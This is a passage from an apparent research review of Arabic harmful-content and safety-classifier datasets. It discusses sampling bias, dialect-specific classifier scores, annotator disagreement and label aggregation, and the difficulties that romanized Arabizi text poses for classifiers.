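Boucherit and Abainia built DziriOFN from public Facebook pages about sport and politics, choosing posts on provocative subjects that had drawn many comments. They kept 8,749 Algerian comments in Arabic script, Latin letters or both. The dataset covers arguments about football, religion and ethnicity well, but abuse in a family quarrel or a private message probably looks different.

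The most recent method uses an existing classifier for the first sorting. For *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis*, Zaghouani and Biswas (2025) ran 600,000 tweets, drawn at random from a pool of 60 million, through ASAD, a toolkit for analysing Arabic social media. They selected 4,000 tweets that its offensive-language detector scored at 80 to 100 percent confidence, 4,000 at 60 to 79 percent, and 2,000 at 1 to 39 percent. They added tweets chosen by sentiment and tweets that ASAD had marked as hate speech, adult content or spam, then removed duplicates, which left 10,000.

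The random start is a strength, but the selection still underrepresents whatever the old detector misses. If ASAD seldom detected Moroccan insults, few of them would enter the high-confidence groups, and a new classifier would be trained on few of them. This would be hard to check because Zaghouani and Biswas did not label the dialects, which they list as a limitation.

All of these methods also raise the share of harmful text far above its natural level. The table includes ArabicDialectSafety, whose annotators wrote their own examples instead of searching for them.

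| Dataset | Source of the texts | Share labelled harmful |
|---|---|---:|
| OSACT 2020 | Tweets that address someone | 19% |
| OSACT 2022 | Tweets with certain emojis | 35% |
| L-HSAB | Group names and public figures' timelines | 38% |
| Let-Mi | Replies to seven journalists | 48% |
| DziriOFN | Comments on provocative posts | 52% |
| Zaghouani and Biswas | Tweets sorted by an older classifier | 60% |
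| ArabicDialectSafety | Prompts written by annotators | 80% |

Published precision and F1 scores depend on the share of harmful text in the test collection. Suppose a classifier catches 80 percent of harmful texts and flags 5 percent of harmless ones. On a collection that is 60 percent harmful, 96 percent of its flags are correct. On ordinary tweets, of which perhaps 1.5 percent are harmful, only about 20 percent are correct, and the F1 for harmful text falls from 0.87 to 0.31. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate don't depend on the share of harmful text, so they give operators a better estimate of performance elsewhere, provided the texts are similar.

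### Scores on a classifier's own dataset

Researchers usually split one collection at random, train the classifier on the larger part and test it on the rest, so both parts have the same quirks. If the word "Syrian" appears mostly in hateful tweets in the training part, it does in the test part too, and a classifier that relies on the word gets a higher score. A stricter test is to train the classifier on one collection and score it on another.

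Such tests are difficult with the existing Arabic datasets. According to a review by Bensalem and colleagues, most of the datasets have been used only in their creators' experiments. Half of the datasets (27) have no official training and test split, so other teams can't reproduce the original scores exactly. The reviewers knew of only one study of bias in the datasets, and it covered six of them.

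Datasets also define the same label differently. In L-HSAB, "abusive" covers insults and profanity that don't demean anyone for their identity. In DziriOFN, it means swearing or sexual content, and insults come under "offensive". Anyone training a classifier on L-HSAB and testing it on DziriOFN would first have to merge the categories into a binary harmful-or-not label. Otherwise, errors caused by the different definitions would look like errors caused by the Algerian dialect.

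Published scores for AraBERT, the most common Arabic encoder in these studies, vary widely between datasets. Alam and colleagues cite an F1 of 0.95 on ADHAR, a 2024 hate speech collection that covers several dialects. Boucherit and Abainia report that the runner-up in OSACT 2020, which used AraBERT, scored 0.90 on offensive language and 0.82 on hate speech. Zaghouani and Biswas obtained 0.79 on their own tweets, and the MAHED entry reached about 0.70. A high score on one collection is therefore a poor guide to performance on another. The drop from 0.95 to 0.70 doesn't measure how much a classifier loses when it is moved between datasets, because the versions of AraBERT and the tasks also differ.

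The clearest direct evidence of such a loss is the English experiment with ToxicChat, where an encoder trained on six older collections scored 30 points lower than one trained on ToxicChat's own chatbot messages. A loss is likely between Arabic dialects too. Bensalem and colleagues point out that offensive words vary by dialect, so a classifier that has learned Lebanese insults may not recognize Algerian ones.

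Boucherit and Abainia's experiments show that classifiers can struggle with a dialect even when trained and tested on the same dataset. Two neural networks trained from scratch on DziriOFN separated harmful comments from normal ones with an accuracy of 0.52, no better than calling every comment harmful. Simple word-counting methods did best, at around 0.75. The researchers blame the small amount of data and the lack of standard spelling, since a method that counts whole words treats each spelling as a different word. They suggest counting short sequences of letters instead, because different spellings of a word still share many letters.

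### ArabicDialectSafety, dialect by dialect

ArabicDialectSafety allows a closer comparison of dialects because every prompt has a dialect label. Zaghouani and colleagues organized the writers into regional teams. The Syrian team wrote the Syrian, Palestinian and MSA prompts, while the Egyptian, Moroccan and Algerian teams each wrote in their own dialect. Over six weeks, the teams wrote unsafe prompts and then safe ones, and stopped when they felt they had covered the main kinds of question.

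The researchers used 70 percent of the prompts for training, 20 percent for testing and 10 percent for tuning. Every dialect appears in each part, so the results show only how well a classifier performs on dialects it was trained on. The table gives the macro-F1 of the best classifier, MARBERTv2, for separating safe from unsafe prompts and for identifying the type of harm.

| Variety | Prompts | Test prompts | Safe or unsafe | Type of harm |
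|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MSA | 11,619 | 2,328 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Syrian | 5,190 | 1,030 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Moroccan | 2,393 | 469 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Egyptian | 2,264 | 438 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Palestinian | 1,601 | 348 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Algerian | 984 | 193 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| All | 24,051 | 4,810 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

MARBERTv2's poor result on Moroccan prompts is barely visible in the average. The model made 143 mistakes in separating safe from unsafe prompts, and roughly 60 of them were on Moroccan prompts, which made up a tenth of the test.

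The amount of training data can't fully explain Moroccan's lower score. Egyptian has slightly fewer prompts than Moroccan and scores 0.96, while Algerian has fewer than half as many and scores 0.95. Zaghouani and colleagues first suggest that Moroccan differs more in vocabulary and has too few training examples. Later they call its training data sufficient and point to the small share of North African text in the pretraining data of Arabic encoders.

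The Algerian test is much easier, so its score is only weak evidence against the pretraining explanation, even though Algerian is also a North African dialect. All 199 safe Algerian prompts are about sex or marriage, and none of the 785 unsafe ones are in that category. A classifier can therefore separate the two groups perfectly by recognizing the topic, without understanding what the user wants. The same is true of Palestinian. The Algerian test also has only about 40 safe prompts, so a few mistakes would change the score noticeably.

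Safe and unsafe Moroccan prompts share three subjects: self-harm, harming others and harassment. The classifier therefore has to distinguish a worried question from a dangerous one, which is closer to the real task. This overlap doesn't fully explain the low score, because safe and unsafe prompts also overlap in MSA and Syrian, which both score 0.96. But those two varieties together have seven times as many prompts as Moroccan, all written by the same team, so the classifier saw far more examples of that team's style.

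The most plausible explanation is that Moroccan has several disadvantages at once, namely overlapping subjects, a modest amount of data, and a dialect far from the others. To separate their effects, researchers would need the same number of prompts on the same subjects in every dialect, with safe and unsafe versions of each.

The Moroccan macro-F1 of 0.69 for the type of harm may exaggerate the gap. Algerian has a macro-F1 of 0.80, but accuracy on this task is 0.81 for both dialects. Moroccan is also the only variety with no prompts about adult content. If the classifier assigns even one Moroccan prompt to that category, common software for calculating macro-F1 includes the category with a score of zero. That zero would lower the average to 0.69 if the other six categories averaged 0.81. Zaghouani and colleagues don't explain how they treated the empty category, so this may not be what happened.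 The equal accuracies still suggest that the two North African dialects are similarly difficult for the classifier.

### What word counts can and cannot show

The simple program that weighs words and letter sequences scored 0.93, which is also puzzling. It beat a general multilingual encoder that had not been fine-tuned, which scored 0.87. Either harmful requests are easy to recognize from their wording, or the dataset makes them easy to recognize.

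The dataset has no safe prompts about fraud, bullying or hate speech, which partly explains the score of 0.93. (According to the paper's text, there are none about adult content either, but its table lists 1,342.) The dataset's counts imply that a program given only the dialect and harm category of each prompt could reach a macro-F1 of about 0.73 at best, so the rest has to come from wording. One unsafe Egyptian prompt is a request for a way to make a gas cylinder explode in an uncle's house, while a safe Syrian one is a question about the difference between a compliment and harassment. If writers tend to phrase unsafe prompts as requests for a method and safe ones as requests for an explanation or advice, word counts will reflect that. Real users are less consistent, since a nurse may ask for a method and a stalker may ask for an explanation.

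The test prompts may also be too similar to the training prompts. Zaghouani and colleagues kept the same meaning across MSA and the dialects where they could, and they note that many harmful expressions are close to MSA anyway. They balanced the split by dialect and category but do not mention keeping versions of the same prompt together. An Egyptian test prompt may therefore have an MSA version in the training data, with many of the same words and the same label. The researchers suggest checking for this by classifying each test prompt based on the most similar training prompts. If this worked nearly as well as MARBERTv2, much of the model's high score would come from the similarity between test and training prompts.

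The dataset is still useful. It shows that a small encoder can learn to sort prompts in six varieties of Arabic when it has labelled examples of each, and it shows a weakness in Moroccan that a single overall score would have hidden. But the encoder would probably score below 0.95 in real conversations, where safe questions about fraud and hatred are common.

The balance of the dataset also affects the comparison with the four general-purpose language models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters and received 14 examples each. Their accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.84, hardly better than the 0.80 a program would get by calling every prompt unsafe. Their macro-F1 was well above that program's 0.44, but they were still poor at recognizing safe prompts, unsafe prompts, or both. Larger models might do better, as might the same models if allowed to reason before answering, but the researchers tested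 neither.

Zaghouani and colleagues also tested each classifier with a tag in front of the prompt that named its dialect. In separating safe from unsafe prompts, the tag made no difference to MARBERTv2 or the word-counting program, and the score of one language model, Llama 3.1, fell from 0.74 to 0.70. In naming the type of harm, MARBERTv2's score rose from 0.89 to 0.90. The researchers conclude that dialect information helps when it is built into a model's internal representations but not when it is a cue in the prompt. The evidence for this is thin, because MARBERTv2's tag was also text in front of the prompt, and three of the language models also gained about 0.01 on the same task.

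A more likely reason for the small effect is that the words of a prompt already indicate its dialect. A tag gives a classifier no information about what Moroccan words mean. The tags in this experiment were correct because people had assigned them, but a live monitor would have to predict the dialect first and would sometimes get it wrong.

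## Why annotators disagree about dialectal text: misunderstanding and differing judgement

The labels in these datasets come from people, who can also misread a dialect. The phrase *ya'tik al-'afiya* means "may you have good health" in Lebanon and Syria but "go to hell" in Morocco. A Moroccan annotator who finds it under a Lebanese post may label a kind remark as abuse, and a Lebanese annotator would disagree.

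Annotators can also disagree about text they all understand. For example, a Saudi YouTube comment describes a wife's duty as obedience and raising the children. Two of three Saudi annotators labelled it sexist. More Saudi annotators probably wouldn't agree either.

If annotators disagree because some misunderstand the dialect, researchers should find people who know it. If they understand the text but judge it differently, researchers should keep the separate votes, because a majority label hides a view that many readers may share.

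### Agreement falls as dialect increases

Keleg and colleagues tested whether annotators agree less on more dialectal text. They looked for collections that mix MSA with several dialects and whose creators had assigned texts to annotators at random, regardless of the annotators' dialects. They also needed the individual votes, or at least the share of annotators who agreed, which many creators don't publish. Nine collections qualified, and because some had labels for more than one task, they yielded 15 datasets.

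They gave every sentence an ALDi score, sorted the sentences into ten bins, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1, and calculated the share of sentences in each bin on which all annotators agreed. In three of the datasets, the task was to name the dialect. The other 12 covered sentiment, sarcasm, stance, speech acts and offensive language, and in eight of them agreement fell significantly as dialectness rose. A regression on individual sentences identified the same eight. These eight results are not fully independent, because three come from one collection of about 4,000 tweets and two from another.

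Offensive language fits the pattern least well. Only one of its three datasets is among the eight, a set of YouTube comments labelled by an Iraqi, an Egyptian and a Libyan. One possible explanation is that annotators can recognise an insult without understanding the rest of the comment. All three annotators labelled one strongly dialectal comment in that set (ALDi score 0.98) as hate speech, and they could have relied on the MSA insult it contains, "you insect". To be sure that a comment is harmless, an annotator has to understand all of it. Across the tasks, agreement fell most consistently for texts with negative labels such as "not offensive" or "not sarcastic".

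As Keleg and colleagues point out, annotators who agree may still be wrong. Three annotators who recognized only the insult in a message would make the same mistake if the writer was quoting it or teasing a friend, and the dataset would record a unanimous label. Annotators who don't know the dialect might struggle more with harmful assistance than with insults, because polite instructions for a crime contain no insult to recognize. This is untested, since none of the 15 datasets covers harmful assistance.

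The study doesn't prove that misunderstanding causes the fall in agreement, because the researchers didn't know which dialects the annotators spoke, and dialectal posts may also be more personal and ambiguous than formal ones. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, had native speakers label YouTube comments in their own dialect. Within each dialect, ALDi scores had almost no relation to whether the annotators disagreed (the correlations ran from −0.03 to 0.09, and none was significant). This is consistent with dialectness being a problem mainly for people who don't speak the dialect, but the comparison is loose because the dataset covers a single task and fewer than 500 comments per dialect.

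ALDi scores also depend on people's ratings. In the instructions reproduced in *ALDi* (2023), annotators were asked how much dialect a sentence contained and warned that "dialect" does not mean a spelling mistake. The organizers of *NADI 2024* (2024), a dialect identification contest, believe that people can judge the amount of dialect only in a dialect they know. The scores may therefore be less reliable for dialects that few of the annotators spoke.

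Keleg and colleagues suggest saving native speakers' time by sending them only the sentences in their dialect with high ALDi scores. Any Arabic speaker can label sentences with low scores, which made up more than half of the text in six of the 15 datasets. Annotators agreed well on the dialect of high-scoring sentences, so software may also identify it more accurately.

### Matching annotators to dialects

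*Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic* (Bergman and Diab, 2022) compared two sets of labels for about 3,000 Facebook posts from each of ten Arab countries. Annotators living in Morocco had labelled all the posts as hateful or benign, and experts from each country then relabelled their own country's posts. The Morocco-based annotators agreed with the experts most often on Moroccan posts, at 87 percent. They were also more lenient towards Moroccan posts than towards those of any other country except Saudi Arabia.

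Bergman and Diab give two possible reasons for the leniency, only the first of which is a matter of understanding. The annotators may have recognized Moroccan jokes and idioms as harmless, or they may have given fellow Moroccans the benefit of the doubt. Agreement among the experts ranged from 64 percent on Egyptian posts to 92 percent on Moroccan ones. The Morocco-based annotators may have done best on Moroccan posts partly because the experts' labels were most consistent there.

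Sarcasm allows a cleaner test of understanding because the writer knows whether a sentence was meant sarcastically. In *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation* (Abu Farha and Magdy, 2022), 22 annotators labelled 1,400 sentences whose writers had already stated the dialect and whether they were being sarcastic. The table gives the annotators' F1 for finding sarcasm. Only figures in the same column are comparable, because sarcasm is much more common in some of the dialects than in others.

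| Annotators' own dialect | Egyptian text | Levantine text | Gulf text | Maghrebi text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Egyptian (11 people) | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Levantine (6) | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Gulf (1) | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Maghrebi (4) | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

Abu Farha and Magdy conclude that annotators tend to do better on their own dialect and on dialects they know. Their table supports this only weakly, since native speakers have no clear lead in any column. Levantine annotators did slightly better than Egyptians on Egyptian text, and Egyptians did slightly better than Levantine annotators on Levantine text. The gaps were larger on Gulf text, where the Egyptian and Maghrebi annotators scored far below the other two groups. With so few annotators, and only one from the Gulf, differences in individual skill could also explain much of the variation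 in scores.

Researchers therefore can't rely on either nationality or self-assessment alone. The Egyptian annotators labelled more than half of the sentences in each of the other varieties as Egyptian, and the Levantine annotators recognized only 29 percent of the Levantine sentences. Bergman and Diab recommend testing each annotator's knowledge of the dialect and its local context. They warn that many Arabs pick up some Egyptian from films and television and may overestimate how well they know it. They also advise researchers to let annotators skip texts they can't follow, and to cover fewer varieties if money is short.

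A simple calculation shows what poor matching can cost. Suppose one native speaker gives the right yes-or-no label 90 percent of the time, two other annotators do so 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right in three situations:

- All three are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 32.4 percent.
- The native speaker and exactly one other are right: 0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 43.2 percent.
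- The native speaker is wrong and both others are right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6 percent.

The majority is right on 79 percent of the texts, so it is less reliable than the native speaker alone. The other two annotators correct the native speaker's mistakes on 3.6 percent of the texts but overrule the native speaker's correct judgements on 14.4 percent.

| Annotators | Majority label is right |
|---|---:|
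| One native speaker alone | 90% |
| One native speaker and two others, independent errors | 79% |
| One native speaker and two others who make identical errors | 60% |
| Three native speakers, independent errors | 97% |

The third row may be more accurate for a phrase like *ya'tik al-'afiya*, because two Moroccans would probably misread it in the same way.

Most of this evidence comes from text in Arabic script. Bergman and Diab left out romanized posts. *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* (2025) covered 11 dialects, with three annotators from each country. Its data contains no Arabizi either, although the paper notes that Arabizi is common in the Maghreb. It is therefore unknown how much harder an unfamiliar dialect is to label when it is written in Latin letters.

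### Native speakers who disagree

Annotators who speak the dialect can still disagree. DziriOFN, the Algerian collection of Facebook comments, includes Arabizi, and all five of its annotators were native speakers. Boucherit and Abainia had two of them label the comments in a first round and the other three in a second, so each comment had two labels. Where the labels conflicted, one of the first two annotators chose the final label.

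The second-round annotators matched the final label on nearly all normal comments, but on only 27.5 percent of offensive ones and 16.9 percent of abusive ones. Boucherit and Abainia suggest that these annotators were used to rough language and considered it normal, or that they were poorly trained. The annotators also sometimes chose "offensive" where the final label was "abusive".

The first two annotators settled every conflict, so the final labels resemble their own. The figures therefore don't show that the second-round annotators were wrong. If the other three had settled the conflicts, DziriOFN might contain far fewer harmful comments, and a classifier trained on it would be more permissive.

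Let-Mi, a dataset of replies to Lebanese women journalists, shows that native speakers can also agree closely. Mulki and Ghanem briefed three Levantine annotators on local idioms and on phrases that had acquired a hostile meaning during the protests. The annotators agreed unanimously on 5,529 of 6,603 tweets, and all three chose different labels for only 53. Some disagreements were about the type of abuse. Two women labelled a tweet that offered a journalist "a perfect slap" as a threat of violence, while the man chose "derailing", but all three considered it misogynistic. The material was also fairly clear-cut, since about three quarters of the misogynistic tweets were labelled as plain slurs.

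Annotators agreed much less in *ArMIS*, a collection of 964 tweets about women. Almanea and Poesio (2022) chose annotators with different religious outlooks: a woman who described herself as liberal, a woman who described herself as moderate, and a man who described himself as conservative. Each judged from their own perspective whether a tweet was misogynistic. The overall kappa was 0.525, and the lowest pairwise kappa was 0.444, between the liberal and the conservative.

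Almanea and Poesio then asked 32 people to label 11 especially controversial tweets, and concluded that beliefs affect these judgements more than gender does. But the direction of the effect is unclear. In the main dataset, the liberal annotator used the misogyny label least often, for 32 percent of the tweets, while the conservative used it for 44 percent. In the follow-up, liberals used it most often, in 80 percent of their judgements, while conservatives used it in 39 percent.

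That second figure comes from only three conservatives, all men. Liberal and moderate men both used the label 73 percent of the time. The statistical tests also treat each person's 11 answers as coming from 11 different people. ArMIS is good evidence that individuals differ, but weak evidence about how religious groups differ. Its tweets are in several dialects and the same three people labelled them all, so some of the disagreement may also come from misunderstanding.

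### MuDAS and its contested comments

Bazaid and Zubiaga designed their dataset, MuDAS, to remove this last problem. It contains 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. For each dialect, three citizens who were born in the country and still lived there labelled all the comments. The researchers added the citizenship and birthplace requirements after a pilot in which they checked only where people lived and some participants' labels differed sharply from the rest. The guidelines define sexism as anything that demeans women, discriminates against them, reinforces stereotypes about them or justifies harm to them.

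| | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No annotator chose "sexist" | 37.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 41.6% |
| One did | 19.5% | 15.1% | 13.6% | 16.1% |
| Two did | 18.3% | 14.5% | 21.2% | 18.1% |
| All three did | 24.4% | 20.1% | 28.0% | 24.3% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.486 | 0.565 | 0.533 | 0.532 |

The annotators disagreed on 34.1 percent of the comments, and the kappa of 0.532 is almost the same as in ArMIS. The tweets and comments differ too much for a strict comparison, but the annotators clearly still disagreed often after being matched to the dialect.

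Carelessness doesn't explain the disagreement either. Bazaid and Zubiaga hid 450 comments with clear answers among the rest, and every annotator labelled at least 95 percent of them correctly. They showed annotators some comments twice, and annotators repeated their label 93.4 percent of the time on average. If these inconsistencies were random and independent, they would split the vote on only about 10 percent of comments.

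A more likely reason is that annotators have different thresholds for calling a comment sexist. One Moroccan annotator labelled 33 percent of the comments sexist and another labelled 55 percent, while the three Egyptian annotators each labelled between 32 and 36 percent. Three people in their twenties or early thirties can't represent a country, so the narrow Egyptian range doesn't mean that Egyptians in general agree about sexism.

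### Three ways to train on a split vote

Annotators voted yes, yes and no on the Saudi comment about a wife's duties. A researcher can turn these votes into a training example in three ways.

The usual method is to train on hard labels, which record only the majority's judgement, so the classifier learns that the comment is sexist, just as if all three annotators had agreed.

With soft labels, the classifier learns the share of votes, here two-thirds "sexist" and one-third "not sexist". These labels preserve how much the annotators disagreed but not who disagreed.

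With per-annotator labels, the classifier has a separate output for each annotator. If three annotators answer yes, yes and no, it learns to predict all three answers. This records who disagreed, but the outputs predict only those annotators' judgements.

To compare the methods, Bazaid and Zubiaga measure the distance between the real and predicted votes as 2|s − ŝ|, where s is the share of annotators who chose "sexist" and ŝ is the classifier's prediction of that share. The difference is doubled to include the equal error in the "not sexist" share. The distance is 0 when the prediction matches the vote exactly, and 2 when the annotators are unanimous and the classifier is certain of the opposite label. For the two-to-one vote, s is 2/3, so a classifier that is certain the comment is sexist (ŝ = 1) has a distance of 2 × 1/3, or about 0.67.

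| Prediction (ŝ) | Distance if the vote was two to one | Distance if all three chose "sexist" |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The table also shows a weakness of averaging this distance over all comments. A classifier can get closer to the annotators on contested comments just by making less confident predictions on every comment, but it then gets further from them on unanimous ones.

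Soft labels largely had this effect. The researchers trained two encoders, MARBERT and AraBERT, with each method, both on single dialects and on all three together. Compared with hard labels, soft labels reduced the distance on contested comments in seven of eight cases and increased it on unanimous ones in six. In the single-dialect tests, the average distance was 0.508 with hard labels, 0.486 with soft labels and 0.470 with per-annotator labels. Macro-F1 stayed between 0.751 and 0.755.

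Almanea and Poesio had found much the same with AraBERT on ArMIS. Its accuracy was 77.8 percent with soft labels, 76.9 percent with majority labels and 78.0 percent with a separate classifier for each annotator. The test set had only 145 tweets, so the best and worst results differ by fewer than two tweets. Keeping the disagreement doesn't seem to harm the yes-or-no decisions, but it doesn't noticeably improve them either.

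None of the methods reliably identified contested comments. One test measures how often a classifier ranks a random contested comment as more uncertain than a random unanimous one. Guessing would score 50 percent. The best encoder in MuDAS scored 67 percent, and a simple word-counting program scored about 60 percent. Some soft-label encoders found many of the contested comments, but only by marking far too many comments as contested. AraBERT marked 56 percent of the Egyptian test comments as contested, when the real share was 25 percent.

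When asked to guess how annotators voted, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra ranked contested comments no better than the word-counting program on most tests. A smaller Arabic model, Fanar-9B, often couldn't follow the instructions. When asked how many of three annotators had answered yes, it gave a number above three for 958 of 1,347 comments.

### Similar scores, different errors

On the combined test of all three dialects, GPT-5.6 Terra scored a macro-F1 of 0.80, and AraBERT, trained on hard labels, scored 0.77. GPT-5.6 Terra hadn't been trained on MuDAS, but its prompt included the annotators' definition of sexism and 24 labelled examples. The difference is small, and it is no longer statistically clear when each system's repeated runs are merged into one decision per comment.

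The systems differ more in the kinds of error they make than in their scores. The next table shows how often each system flagged comments that the annotators all labelled the same way.

| Unanimous comments in the combined test | Encoders flagged | GPT-5.6 Terra flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| All three annotators chose "not sexist" | 12–14% | 18–23% |
| All three annotators chose "sexist" | 78–80% | 93% |

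False alarms made up 71 to 86 percent of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors, while the encoders' errors were divided fairly evenly between false alarms and misses. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe the two less exactly, as erring in opposite directions. The encoders did miss many more than GPT-5.6 Terra of the comments that every annotator considered sexist.

One of the researchers' tests covered 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged and both encoders passed. In 35 of them, the writer gave religious advice, mostly on how women should dress or behave. For example, one Egyptian woman told another that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women, not a choice. None of the three annotators considered that sexist. Another 22 were neutral discussions of gender roles, money or law.

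The encoders missed 73 sexist comments that GPT-5.6 Terra caught. Of these, 21 were longer comments containing a sexist generalization, and 20 prescribed roles for women or praised them patronizingly. The comment about a wife's duties was one of them. Encoders trained on only about 1,500 comments per dialect may depend on openly insulting words, which such comments lack. One person categorized the errors, so the exact counts are less certain than the general pattern.

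As with annotators, it can be unclear whether a classifier misunderstands a text or judges it differently. GPT-5.6 Terra may have a bias against religious language, or it may apply a stricter standard for sexism. On the Moroccan comments, it agreed 83 to 85 percent of the time with the two annotators who used the "sexist" label most, and 73 percent with the third. That suggests a stricter standard, although any system that flags many comments will agree more with annotators who do the same.

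Most systems also did worst on Egyptian comments. Neither the mix of clear and contested comments nor their level of dialectness explains most of this gap. The systems may interpret Egyptian less accurately, or the three Egyptian annotators may have used an unusual threshold when labelling. Bazaid and Zubiaga can't separate these explanations because each dialect had its own annotators. They plan to have new Egyptian annotators label some of the same comments and to have each group label comments from the other two dialects.

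### If the monitor has to decide anyway

An output monitor must either let a response through or act on it, even when annotators disagree, so an operator could argue that the majority label is enough. The MuDAS results partly support this. Soft and per-annotator labels didn't improve the yes-or-no decisions, and no method identified contested comments reliably enough to send them to a human reviewer.

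Labelling by majority vote is a decision about how cautious to be. In MuDAS, 42 percent of the comments are sexist by majority vote. The figure would be 58 percent if one vote were enough and 24 percent if all three were required. An operator might want to act on a single vote for a possible threat but require all three for a crude joke, which is possible only if the dataset's creators kept the individual votes.

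*Bielik Guard* (2026), a family of safety classifiers for Polish, is trained on the percentage of annotators who chose each category, such as hate or self-harm. For testing, the developers count a text as belonging to a category if at least 60 percent of annotators chose it, and they convert the classifier's scores to yes or no at a threshold of 0.5. The product still gives definite answers, but someone who disagrees with the 60 percent rule can change it without relabelling the texts.

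The votes also make test results more informative. In MuDAS, the hard-label encoders and GPT-5.6 Terra misclassified 30 to 45 percent of contested comments and 9 to 23 percent of unanimous ones. A contested comment is one where one of the three annotators disagreed with the majority, so many of these "errors" only match the minority annotator's label. Missing a comment that all three annotators considered sexist is a more serious failure, but ordinary macro-F1 counts both the same.

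However, votes are useful in this way only if the annotators understood the text. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, argues that disagreement between annotators "is not noise" but reflects their social position. That is plausible for people who know the language well. In the earlier calculation with one native speaker and two others, the three would split on 66 percent of the texts even if they had no difference of opinion. A classifier trained on soft labels from those votes would learn to give uncertain predictions for clear sentences.

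*Bielik Guard* deliberately reports no agreement figures, on the grounds that they assume a single correct label. Without them, readers have a harder time noticing careless or confused annotators. Hidden questions with clear answers, as in MuDAS, avoid this problem by testing whether annotators understand the task without forcing them to agree on the hard cases.

The operator's argument is strongest for harmful assistance, where people seem to disagree less. The ArabicDialectSafety annotators, for example, agreed far more on fraud than the MuDAS annotators did on sexism. For a request to build a fake antivirus program, finding annotators who understand the dialect probably matters more than recording their disagreements. But on religious advice, jokes and remarks about women's roles, a monitor trained only on majority labels enforces the views of whichever two annotators agreed.

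## Romanization: one word, many spellings

Romanized text is hard for a classifier even when every annotator agrees on the label. Researchers who merged four collections of Arabizi in 2023 found seven spellings of the Arabic word قلب ("heart"): *alb* and *aleb* in Lebanese posts, and *9alb*, *kalb*, *galb*, *guelb* and *gelb* in Algerian ones. *Kalb* can also stand for كلب ("dog"), which is an insult. People can usually tell from context which word the writer meant, but a classifier trained only on Arabic script has no examples linking either word to any of these spellings.

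Many people write their language in Latin letters. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) sampled WhatsApp messages that mothers, pregnant women and caregivers had sent to a health organization in India. Of 860 messages in Hindi, 702 were romanized, as were 383 of 523 in Telugu and 87 of 212 in Nepali.

### Why a classifier trained on native script fails

Without a standard spelling, one word can be written in many ways. *A Unified Model for Arabizi Detection and Transliteration using Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Shazal, Usman and Habash, 2020) reports 24 spellings of *habibi* ("my beloved") in a collection of Egyptian text messages and chats, including *7abiby*, *hbebe* and *7apipy*. Writers also often leave out vowels. One Hindi message in the health data asks what to do in the eighth month of pregnancy: "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye". The word *krna* is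 *karna* ("to do") without its first vowel.

Digits are a separate difficulty because they stand for single letters in Arabizi, while English writers use them for whole words, as in "I want 2 go". A cleaning step that deletes digits turns *3shan* ("because") into *shan* and *e7na* ("we") into *ena*. A program that treats digits as a sign of Arabizi can mistake English for Arabizi. Shehadi and Wintner (2022), in *Identifying Code-switching in Arabizi*, trained a program to recognize Arabizi words, and it sometimes mislabelled terms such as "20GB" in English sentences.

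One spelling can also stand for several words. In the Egyptian messages, *arfo* can mean "I know it", "they made me loathe" or "its nastiness". Romanized Bangla uses the same letters for long and short vowels, and *s* for several consonants.

Some spellings are also words in other languages. *Men*, a word in English, means "from" or "who" in Arabizi. When Shehadi and Wintner searched Twitter for *mazboot*, which means "alright" in Lebanese, they got many posts in Hindi, where it means "strong". They gave up on *baddi* ("I want") and *balki* ("maybe") because both are common names in India.

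Spelling matters because an encoder's tokenizer splits text into tokens, and each token has a vector, a list of numbers that the encoder learned from the token's contexts. The tokenizer might keep كلب whole, with a vector based on many Arabic sentences. It might split *kelb*, a romanized spelling of the same word, into *ke* and *lb*, whose vectors come mostly from English, French or Turkish. When researchers fine-tune the encoder on insults in Arabic script, it learns that the vector for كلب often signals an insult, but almost nothing about *ke* and *lb*, which seldom appear in that data.

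Language identification tools also misidentify romanized text. Shehadi and Wintner ran four standard tools on 100 sentences of Arabizi, and none recognized any sentence as Arabic. One labeled 43 sentences Somali and 25 Indonesian. A monitor that uses such a tool to choose a classifier would choose the wrong one for these sentences.

Tokenizers often split romanized words into more pieces than the same words in native script. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that a tokenizer designed for Indian languages uses 2.1 tokens per word for Bangla in its own script and 3.4 in Latin letters. For Tamil, the figures are 2.3 and 6.0. Both sets of figures come from a formal romanization scheme, so they don't capture the variety of informal spelling. Tokenizers designed mainly for English show the opposite pattern. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) cites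 work in which romanized text needed only a half to a quarter as many tokens as native script. A high token count for romanized text is therefore a sign that the tokenizer's designers had little of it in mind, but a low count doesn't mean that the model understands the words.

### Converting the text back to its own script

One remedy is to change the text instead of the classifier. A program finds the Arabizi words, converts them to Arabic script and passes the result to an ordinary Arabic classifier.

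*Arabizi Detection and Conversion to Arabic* (Darwish, 2013) describes an early system of this kind. Its detector labels each word as Arabizi, English or other, based on the word, its letter sequences and its neighbours. Trained on 522 tweets, it correctly labelled 98.5 percent of the words in a separate test. Shehadi and Wintner later labelled about 95 percent of words correctly using six categories, including French and words shared by several languages. Their detectors found 95 percent of the Arabizi words but only 43 to 64 percent of the French ones, for which they had few examples. That is a drawback in the Maghreb, where people often mix Arabic with French.

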